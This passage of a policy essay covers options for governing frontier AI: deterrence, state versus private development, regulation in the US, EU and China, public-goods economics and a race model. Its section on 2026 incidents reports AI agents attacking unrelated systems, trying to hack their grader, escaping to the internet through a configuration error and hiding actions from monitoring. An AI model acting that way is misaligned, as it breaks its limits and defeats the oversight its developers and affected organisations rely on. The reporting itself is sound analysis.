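They argue that a US project close to building superintelligence would threaten China with domination if it succeeded and possible catastrophe if the Americans lost control of it. Either result would be bad enough to justify drastic action. The project would also be hard to hide, because its data centres would need thousands of workers and enormous supplies of power. Stopping it would be cheaper than matching it. China could recruit insiders, quietly corrupt a training run, attack the power supply or, as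 a last resort, bomb the data centres.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the great powers are already in this standoff, and that states should make it more stable by agreeing on which projects would provoke an attack. A Manhattan Project for AI would make it less stable, because it would show other countries that one was trying to win outright, and it would rely on them to wait while it finished.

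One reply is that ownership hardly matters to a frightened rival. Chinese officials would have as much reason to fear superintelligence from OpenAI as from the Department of Energy, especially since the US government can already tell American companies what to release. The capability would be as threatening under either owner, but ownership could still affect how China judges American intent. Chinese officials might believe that a company wanted customers, but they would find that hard to believe of a secret military programme whose stated purpose was to beat China.

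In a 2025 commentary, Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND doubted that sabotage could be such a reliable deterrent. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is unmistakable and its effects are certain. Nobody knows which training run would produce superintelligence, so a rival might strike too early or too late. A developer can resume work from backups after an attack. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

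These points weaken the claim that rivals could hold each other back for long. They do less to justify a crash programme, since a country can launch a foolish attack, and an attack that only delays the project could still kill people. A better argument for a state project is that a government would be ready for sabotage in a way that companies are not, because it could put data centres on military bases and threaten to retaliate. But the security that Aschenbrenner wants would remove some of the visibility on which the standoff depends, and a rival that can no longer see inside the project may assume the worst and act sooner.

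A government can also negotiate, which no company can do on its behalf. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the project develop ways to verify an international agreement, such as controls built into AI chips, and plan how to use any lead without violence or threats to other countries' sovereignty. She admits this may prove impossible, in which case she would have the project put diplomacy ahead of winning. The Commission's version would make that very difficult, because Congress would have funded the programme to reach AGI first.

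## The case for private development under public direction

A government may not need to own an AI developer to keep model weights well guarded and have the power to stop a dangerous release. Under public direction, it would set conditions for private companies, some in statutes and others in agreements that a company can leave.

The United States already uses this arrangement in other risky industries. Private companies design airliners and medicines but cannot sell them until a federal agency approves them. Supporters of public direction think frontier AI could work the same way, and they hope to keep the investment and talent that a state takeover would put at risk.

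### Conditions from training to release

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches how such conditions might build up. He starts from computing power because officials can measure it in advance, whereas they often learn what a model can do only after it is trained. Training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, would bring extra duties. He expects governments to raise this threshold over time so that it covers only a few models.

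The duties would tighten in stages:

- **Training.** A developer first tells the government about a planned run. Later it must submit a written case that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually it may have to wait for approval, as companies do before a rocket launch.
- **Security.** A developer first describes how it protects its weights. Later it must meet fixed standards, with help from intelligence agencies at the highest levels of RAND's scale.
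- **Data centres.** Owners first report very large computing jobs. Later, auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be working on a run that nobody had declared.
- **Release.** A developer first shares its own test results. Later, outsiders test the model too, and a regulator can demand more safeguards before allowing the release.

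A company that refused to take part would lose permission to gather the chips it needs. This makes the scheme enforceable, but only as long as large training runs remain the main source of progress. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if developers found far more efficient methods or learned to spread training across many sites, since a threshold based on computing power would then miss dangerous models.

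### Soft nationalization

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted in 2024 that the American government would gradually take control of AI companies, a process they called soft nationalization. Officials would add powers as national security concerns grew, with full public ownership as a last resort. Cheng and Katzke list 13 groups of such powers, or levers. Most range from mild to severe, and the main ones can be roughly ordered by severity.

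| Rung | Example | What the state gains |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Developers disclose large training runs, chips and major customers | Knowledge of who is building what |
| Inspection | Officials work inside the company, as federal inspectors do at nuclear power plants | A way to check the reports |
| Security rules | Researchers need clearances, and some research becomes secret | A say over who can reach the weights and methods |
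| Licences | A company needs approval for a training run, a release or a large customer | A veto |
| Control of computing power | Officials cap or allocate the use of chips | Influence over how fast each developer moves |
| Board seats and special shares | Government directors vote on strategy, or officials approve executives | A voice before the company decides |
| Compulsory contracts | A company must devote staff and computing power to military work | The power to start work as well as stop it |

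Most of these tools restrain a company. A licensing office can keep a model off the market, but it can't make the developer build something for the navy. Compulsory contracts can, and the Defense Production Act is the legal basis usually proposed for them. The public shareholdings that Sanders and Altman proposed could come with board seats, though a small stake might not.

In one of Cheng and Katzke's hypothetical scenarios, American intelligence learns in 2029 that China is developing swarms of drones that fight without human control. The US government responds by requiring clearances for key researchers, restricting what they may share abroad, placing government representatives on company boards and making the companies put substantial resources into military AI. Cheng and Katzke classify this as only a medium degree of control.

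They describe a trend and expressly decline to recommend any of the levers. They expect piecemeal control because a takeover would be hard to carry out. Google and Meta have integrated their AI laboratories with the rest of their businesses, shareholders would fight in court, and officials would fear losing the American lead. The term is too broad, since it covers even a duty to report, which is ordinary regulation that banks also face. When a reader objected, they agreed that the term fits the milder levers badly.

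Events since 2024 support the prediction that government control would grow, but the government has not moved steadily from weaker to stronger controls. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report large training runs, the weakest of these controls, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. In June 2026 the government went straight to a much stronger control when it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its strongest models.

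### Company, national and allied projects compared

Belfield also asks who should run the project that builds advanced AI. He compares a project led by large technology companies, one led by a single government, and one that the United States runs with its allies and with companies. He ranks them on seven criteria, with 1 as the best.

| Criterion | Meaning | Company | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
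| Legitimate | People accept the process as fair, and it spreads the benefits widely | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Its defences keep the model away from people who would misuse it | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | It deploys a model only after rigorous tests show that a catastrophic accident will not follow | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | It avoids a race that leads to shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | It does not provoke instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
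| Hard to misuse | Whoever controls the AI would struggle to turn it against other people's rights | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | It could actually happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Companies do badly on safety because they race for customers and do not bear all the harm they might cause. They come last on legitimacy because private owners would make decisions for everyone. A national project can impose the strictest security, but it frightens other countries and puts great power in one government's hands. The allied project comes first on five criteria because several elected governments would have to agree to its decisions. It comes last on feasibility.

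These ranks are Belfield's own judgments, presented as a contribution to the debate, not its resolution. They also don't show how large the differences are. Adding them up gives the company and national projects 16 points each and the allied project 10. But a project that governments never agree to create would protect nobody, so the allied project's last place on feasibility could outweigh its other ranks.

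The company column also leaves out what public direction might achieve. Belfield's own rules on security and release would raise a private developer's scores for security and safety. A company under those rules might outscore a national project on several criteria while still being far easier to set up. Legitimacy would be harder to improve, because the owners would still take most of the profits and make most of the decisions.

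### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield models his partnership on the F-35 fighter programme. Lockheed Martin leads it under the American government, with subcontractors in several countries, and allies receive work and access according to how much they contribute. He admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns. He thinks it is a better model than CERN, the European physics laboratory often proposed as a model for AI, because CERN's research has little military use and rivals can safely share it.

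The partners would include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European states, along with companies such as Nvidia, Google and Anthropic. They would start with a pilot, ordering the next generation of AI chips in advance. If the pilot worked, they would increase the investment, bring the remaining frontier projects into the partnership and finally seek agreements with adversaries. The data centres would be in the United States, and American agencies would guard them.

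The first attraction for Washington is money. Belfield expected frontier data centres to need hundreds of billions of dollars, so much that a company would be staking its future on one. That argument is weaker now that private companies spend such sums in a single year. His point about resources remains more convincing. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that are essential to advanced chip factories, and TSMC makes most advanced chips at its factories in Taiwan, so allies can offer or withhold things that American money cannot quickly replace.

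The partnership might also be less alarming to China. An American president would find it hard to prepare a surprise attack with a new AI system if several governments and companies had to know about the training run. The project could also show adversaries redacted safety assessments. But every additional partner gives spies another way into the project, and Washington would have to share some benefits it might prefer to keep.

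Belfield expects the American government to make the final decisions after informing or consulting its allies. The allies would then add legitimacy and restraint mainly because they could leave and take their chips and money with them. They would probably not dare to leave, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military protection. The June order against Anthropic has probably made allies more eager for guaranteed access and less willing to trust an American promise of it.

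### Intelsat and a single consortium

In January 2026, Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world should prepare for very advanced AI, proposed giving other countries a more definite say. Its set of papers, *The International AGI Project Series*, takes as its model Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite system. Intelsat began in 1964, and its American member was Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose. Forethought prefers Intelsat to CERN and the Manhattan Project as a model because AGI, like satellite communication, would have mostly commercial uses.

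Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* contains a draft treaty to create an organisation for developing AGI, defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop the models, but the organisation would own them, and its members would ban frontier training anywhere else.

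The United States would hold 52 percent of the organisation's votes, enough to pass ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which company gets the contract and when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. It could block a major decision alone but would need allied votes to pass one. The organisation would also split the encrypted weights among the founders, and each founder's leaders could trigger switches that shut down the data centres.

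This plan gives allies real power over a few questions and leaves daily management to Washington, so it is more practical than most international schemes. But an American government that leads anyway would have to accept foreign leaders having the means to turn off its computers, and Forethought concedes that Washington might refuse. The author has also become more hesitant about the idea, partly because commercial incentives might solve more of the safety problem than he once expected. Forethought does not currently plan to continue the work.

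*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) goes well beyond public direction. The proposal, which first appeared in 2023, would make a Multinational AGI Consortium the only body in the world allowed to develop AGI. Everyone else would have to train models with fewer than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 used 20 times as many, so the cap would end private frontier development. The proposal would also need the agreement of China and every other country able to build a large data centre, which makes it the least feasible of these plans.

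### Washington's voluntary reviews

The American government has so far relied on agreements with American companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* adds that developers often hand over versions of their models with reduced safeguards, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do.

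Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the intelligence agencies a role in assessing AI models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials.

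The order states that it does not authorize anyone to create a compulsory licence for new models. Its threshold covers only cyber abilities, although CAISI also tests for biological and chemical dangers. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass them, but it also prevents outsiders from judging the tests' quality. An official told CBS News that the administration finalized the detailed framework in August (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published it in September.

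On 29 September, after several safety failures at leading developers, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Kumari's *US AI accord* describes four layers of protection: technical controls on each model, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe a testing method. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

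Five days after the signing, Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer among the group's members. The group therefore brings together officials who buy AI, regulate companies and collect intelligence. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and Trump can change its instructions at any time.

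The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies. According to the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The statement's wording is weakest for the board committees, whose members have the most power to stop a release. Each company "will aim to have" its committee meet by that same January date to review compliance.

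### Illinois and the other states

Several states have preferred statutes. California's disclosure law is in force, and New York's law on frontier models takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has gone further with a law that requires independent audits. Under a disclosure law, the public mostly learns what a company says about itself. An auditor can check those statements against internal records, provided that the company cannot hide the records or easily replace an auditor it dislikes.

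The federal government may block these state AI laws. Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"* describes a December 2025 order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws they consider onerous. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the department later joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and that a bipartisan draft bill would create federal rules for AI and temporarily override some state ones.

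One national rule would be simpler for developers than several audits. But the administration has been attacking binding state rules while offering voluntary federal ones in their place. If courts blocked Illinois's law before Congress acted, no American government could require the audits that the companies have now promised to arrange themselves.

### Binding powers in the European Union

The European Union has the clearest legal powers over private developers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of Belfield's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

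Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine a model directly or through independent experts, and require a developer to fix a problem. It can also restrict a model's sale in Europe or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need approval before releasing a model, so the Commission will often act only after customers have it.

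These powers apply to American companies because they sell in Europe, but they do not cover much of what worries defence ministries. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission also cannot order a company to build something, and it cannot post guards at a data centre in Texas. If a developer leaves the European market rather than comply, Europeans lose the product, but the model and its dangers remain. Europe's experience will be most useful as evidence of whether an outside authority can enforce safety duties without driving developers away.

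### How China directs private developers

China combines private ownership with the most extensive state direction. Since August 2023, companies have had to register generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if the services are offered to the Chinese public and could influence public opinion. The services must first pass a security assessment, and hundreds have done so. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model has to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it should not answer.

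This is a real licence, but it mainly concerns political speech. The 2023 rules exempt research and services that the public cannot use, so they let a developer train a very dangerous model without permission. American officials, by contrast, have tested models for hacking and weapons knowledge but left developers free to release them.

Beijing also influences companies through ownership, law and financial incentives. State-backed funds have bought 1 percent stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and the ByteDance stake came with a board seat. A 2017 law requires every organization to assist national intelligence work, which gives officials a broader claim on private developers than any American agency has. Subsidized computing power and state contracts reward companies that follow official priorities.

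Such direction can delay a firm's work. Beijing wants Huawei's chips to replace Nvidia's, and the Financial Times reported in 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on them. After the training repeatedly failed, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for that stage and released the model late. China's arrangements also show how easily a government can use such powers for censorship, which is a reason for democracies to write down what their officials may demand.

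### Whether voluntary terms bind anyone

A developer can ignore the American arrangements without breaking the law. Miotti's criticism of earlier company policies also applies to them. Companies decide for themselves how much risk to take, and nobody can punish one that breaks its word. He also objects that the maker of a risky product normally has to show that it is safe, whereas under such policies an AI developer may continue until somebody shows that its model is dangerous. Google and Anthropic have already dropped promises that became hard to keep, and developers could drop a promise to the White House too.

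*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the June order as voluntary in form but notes how much it sets up, including the NSA's tests and the review period. Congress could make the procedure compulsory fairly quickly once the tests and the staff to run them exist. *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review*, from the law firm Steptoe, notes that participation comes with incentives.

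Companies also have reason to comply with official requests that aren't legally binding, as OpenAI did when it postponed GPT-5.6. A developer that wants government contracts, or fears an order like the one against Anthropic, may cooperate as fully as if the law required it.

Such pressure changes what companies do, but it is a poor substitute for a rule. It most affects companies that sell to the federal government and least affects foreign developers that publish their model weights. It can also disappear after an election or a friendly phone call. The public cannot tell whether it is working. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration was developing safety measures with the companies in secret, and that lawmakers called its strategy "ad-hoc". The auditor's findings do not go to the government under any of the accord's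 four layers.

The objection therefore holds against Washington's present system but not against public direction in general, since the European Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Congress could answer it by making the 30-day review and the audits compulsory. The administration seems unlikely to ask for that soon. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the accord's signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

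### Whether regulators come to depend on the companies

Binding rules would not help much if the companies could shape them. Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the June order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked parts of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The accord gives the companies an even more direct role, since they will meet to write their own safety standards.

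Regulators also depend on companies for skilled people. Elizabeth Kelly, who led CAISI under Biden, now works at Anthropic. Tom's Hardware reports that Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to lead CAISI, and that officials concerned about his ties to the company forced him out after four days. The government was right to worry about conflicts of interest, but if it turns away experts who have given up their shares, it will have to rely more on what the companies choose to tell it.

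Washington's treatment of Anthropic doesn't show that it is free of the industry's influence, since a government can be too soft on the industry as a whole and still punish a company it dislikes. Both problems are worse when officials negotiate privately, because outsiders can't compare how they treat different developers.

A government that bought Anthropic would still depend on the company's researchers to explain the models. A regulator separate from the developer at least has no product of its own to defend. It can also check its work against that of other testers, such as Britain's AISI.

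Older industries offer some practical ways to keep regulators independent of the companies they oversee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors to new plants after several years so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect. A regulator for AI could do the same, make staff wait before joining a company they had tested, and publish its reasons for clearing a model. Congress could also charge developers a levy and let the regulator spend it on auditors, so that companies do not hire their own.

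## Whether competing developers supply enough safety

How strict a regulator has to be depends on how careful competing companies would be without one. Every frontier developer has selfish reasons to spend money on safety, since a serious accident would drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. But most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company, so a company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing one.

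### Samuelson's condition

In 1954 the American economist Paul Samuelson published "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure", a paper on how much of a public good a society should produce. He traced the theory to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the preceding 75 years.

Somebody deciding whether to buy another loaf of bread needs to ask only what the loaf is worth to them, because nobody else will eat it. Everyone benefits from the same unit of a public good at the same time, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each person. Society has the right amount when

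MB<sub>1</sub> + MB<sub>2</sub> + … + MB<sub>N</sub> = MC

Each MB is a marginal benefit, the most that one of the N people would give up for one more unit, and MC is the marginal cost of producing that unit. If the benefits add up to more than the cost, society has too little of the good, because the beneficiaries could pay for another unit and still come out ahead. For example, a safety measure that costs $100,000 and is worth $1 to each of a million people is worth ten times its cost, but no single person would pay for it.

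Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, points out that this simple rule assumes taxes do not distort people's choices. Real taxes usually do, for instance by making work less rewarding, and this distortion can raise the true cost of a measure the government pays for. A private company has a different problem, because it compares the cost only with its own benefit and ignores the other benefits in the sum.

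### Which kinds of safety a company can sell

Customers will pay for some kinds of safety. A bank wants a coding agent that does not delete or leak its records, and it can change suppliers if the agent does. The developer that prevents such failures earns most of the benefit, so competition should supply a good deal of this kind of safety without government help.

A filter that stops a model from helping with a biological weapon is much harder to sell. It protects everyone, including people who never use the model, so an honest customer benefits no more than anyone else, and the filter may block a harmless question. Stronger protection for model weights is similarly hard to sell.

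Published safety research and warnings are almost pure public goods, because anyone, including rivals, can use them without paying. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but everyone who relies on those standards can now prepare without buying anything from Anthropic.

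Developers have a strong but limited incentive to keep their AI agents under control. A developer whose agent breaks into another company's network faces embarrassment, investigations and perhaps a large bill, so it has good reason to prevent such accidents. But that incentive stops growing once the damage to others exceeds what the developer owns, because it can't lose more than that.

### A safeguard that costs 10

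In an example with invented numbers, a safeguard costs a developer 10 and reduces total expected harm (the size of the damage multiplied by its probability) by 25. The developer would have borne 4 of that harm and other people 21. The developer skips the safeguard because it would spend 10 to save 4, although society as a whole would gain 15.

| Arrangement | What the decision-maker weighs against the cost of 10 | Adopts the safeguard? |
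|---|---|---|
| No outside pressure | 4 | No |
| Liability for all harm to others | 4 + 21 = 25 | Yes |
| Liability, but the developer can pay only part of the damage | 4 + 5 = 9 | No |
| A rule for every developer, with an expected penalty of 8 | 4 + 8 = 12 | Yes |
| Public ownership, counting harm to everyone | 25 | Yes |
| Public ownership, counting only harm at home | 9 | No |

Liability makes the developer pay for the damage. It need not cover all of it, because the developer will adopt the safeguard if it expects to pay at least 6 of the 21 in expected damage, or about 29 percent. But victims may be unable to prove which model an attacker used, and a court cannot collect money that a company does not have. Suppose the 21 comes from a one-in-a-thousand chance of damage worth 21,000, and the developer could pay only 5,000. Its expected payment is then 5, too little to change its decision.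 Nuclear liability law addresses the same problem partly by requiring insurance.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI companies to remain liable even when they comply with new safety rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). But *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei rejects the view that liability is enough by itself. Mowshowitz agrees because he thinks incentives would still be misaligned.

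A rule for every developer has an advantage that the table leaves out. Suppose a mission-bound company values a safeguard at 12, counting 4 for its own benefit and 8 for the benefit to other people. It would willingly pay the safeguard's cost of 10. But if a rival skips the safeguard, releases its model sooner and takes business worth 5, the careful company's total cost rises to 15 and it drops the safeguard. A rule that also binds the rival removes the loss of 5. A company can therefore sincerely ask the government to require a safeguard that it has not adopted by choice.

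Rules can also waste money when they apply to the wrong companies. David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", because large developers can afford fixed costs that the makers of small custom models cannot. If a small model could cause only 3 in expected harm, making its developer spend 10 would leave society 7 worse off. Exempting weak models would mostly answer this objection. The exemption should depend on what the model can do. Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter.

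A government that owned the developer could count the full 25, but its officials might not, because they answer only to voters at home. If foreigners would bear 16 of the 25, officials who counted only domestic harm would see a benefit of 9 and would also skip the safeguard.

### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman use game theory to work out how rivalry between developers affects their precautions. They wrote the paper for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University.

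In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins.

The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

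Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The calculation is simplest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team values its own success at e more than a rival's. The gain is therefore εse/μ.
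2. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those victories are now riskier by ε. The loss is ε/n.
3. The team has no reason to change its safety once the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en). If this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

The chance of disaster, 1 − s, rises with the number of teams and with their enmity, and falls as μ grows. When μ is large, ability matters more than cutting corners, so a team gains little by taking risks.

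The paper also covers a case in which each team knows only its own capability and another in which everyone knows everyone's. Its formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

| What the teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 4, two teams | μ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 5% | 4% |
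| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

A more surprising result is that the race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes fewer precautions when its lead over the second-place team is smaller. That lead tends to shrink as the number of teams grows.

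The AI industry is closest to this last case. Public tests rank new models within days, and American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to a passage from Amodei's November essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

The model covers knowledge of capability, not of precautions, so it doesn't follow that developers should keep everything secret. In OpenAI's 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, complain that they make major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A company that could see its rivals' precautions would have less reason to fear that its own put it at a disadvantage. Armstrong and colleagues also recognise that secrecy can hinder agreements.

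OpenAI has begun publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, as a possible basis for shared limits on capability. In the race model, revealing capability without agreeing on limits could make the race more dangerous.

### What the race model leaves out

The model has only one race, and only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, several companies sell comparable AI systems at the same time, and second place can be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which weakens the pressure to win any one race. But the companies race again with every new system, and a developer in fifth place can also have a dangerous accident.

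The model also treats precautions only as a disadvantage to the team that takes them. A reader on the forum LessWrong's page *ai arms race* objected that teams may need some safety for their AI to work in the real world at all. Customers pay for this kind of safety, and it should make a real race less dangerous than the formulas suggest. Another suggestion on the page was to add a government regulator, which the original model lacks.

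The percentages in the table are therefore useless as forecasts. The model is more useful for showing which changes push developers towards caution, such as less hostility, fewer competitors (in most cases), and technical methods that reward skill more than risk-taking.

### The incidents of 2026

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a swarm of agents attacking systems unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their performance. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet's computers.

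He added that it would be wrong to dismiss this as one company's failure, since less severe incidents had happened across the industry. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models broke into three organisations during badly configured security tests. OpenAI has been reviewing what its agents did, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

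These are externalities, because Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's decision about how tightly to confine its agents. But OpenAI also bore much of the harm itself, through investigations, bad publicity and demands for regulation, which gave it a strong reason to respond.

### How long the companies stopped

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. In September, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The company tightened security, had teams of agents try to escape, and repaired the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

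OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set. By mid-November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted better security for its weights and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably acts as its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others will follow. Smaller research projects continue.

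| Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | February to June |
| OpenAI | Part of its frontier training | Two weeks in August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days in September |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November |

These decisions count against the crudest version of the theory, in which a competing company never stops unless forced to. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Amodei, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, said that holding back Mythos probably erased much of a lead of several months.

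That blog is sceptical of Anthropic's latest delay. Outsiders never saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone will judge when its safety work is good enough to continue. The company probably didn't invent the delay, since its share prospectus had already mentioned one of more than a month, and a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But Anthropic's new products arrived on time, and its shares rose on the day of Amodei's essay. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) likewise notes that both companies kept releasing frontier models, saying they meant to moderate the pace, not stop.

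Most of the pauses also fit Samuelson's theory reasonably well. OpenAI paused after accidents that threatened the company itself. Anthropic's six-week pause is better evidence of concern for others because no accident forced it, though stronger protection for its model weights also guards the company's own property. The pauses show that developers will accept several weeks of delay for safety, but they are weak evidence of what developers would do if safety required a year.

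The companies also missed some of their own weaknesses. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported in October that AI agents inside OpenAI could have hidden hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

### Whether a company can slow down alone

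In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the government to support a worldwide effort to slow the automation of AI research. They described intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access as employees, and asked the industry and governments to agree on a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within a nine-hour span. The voluntary White House accord followed at the end of the month.

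Eleven weeks after his first essay, Congress had passed nothing. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would require five things:

- Developers assess the risks of training and using a model internally, as well as of selling it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test and audit the models.
- Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
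- A developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a new, more capable model to improve later ones.
- The government can block training or deployment if a model's capabilities pass set limits before its safeguards have caught up.

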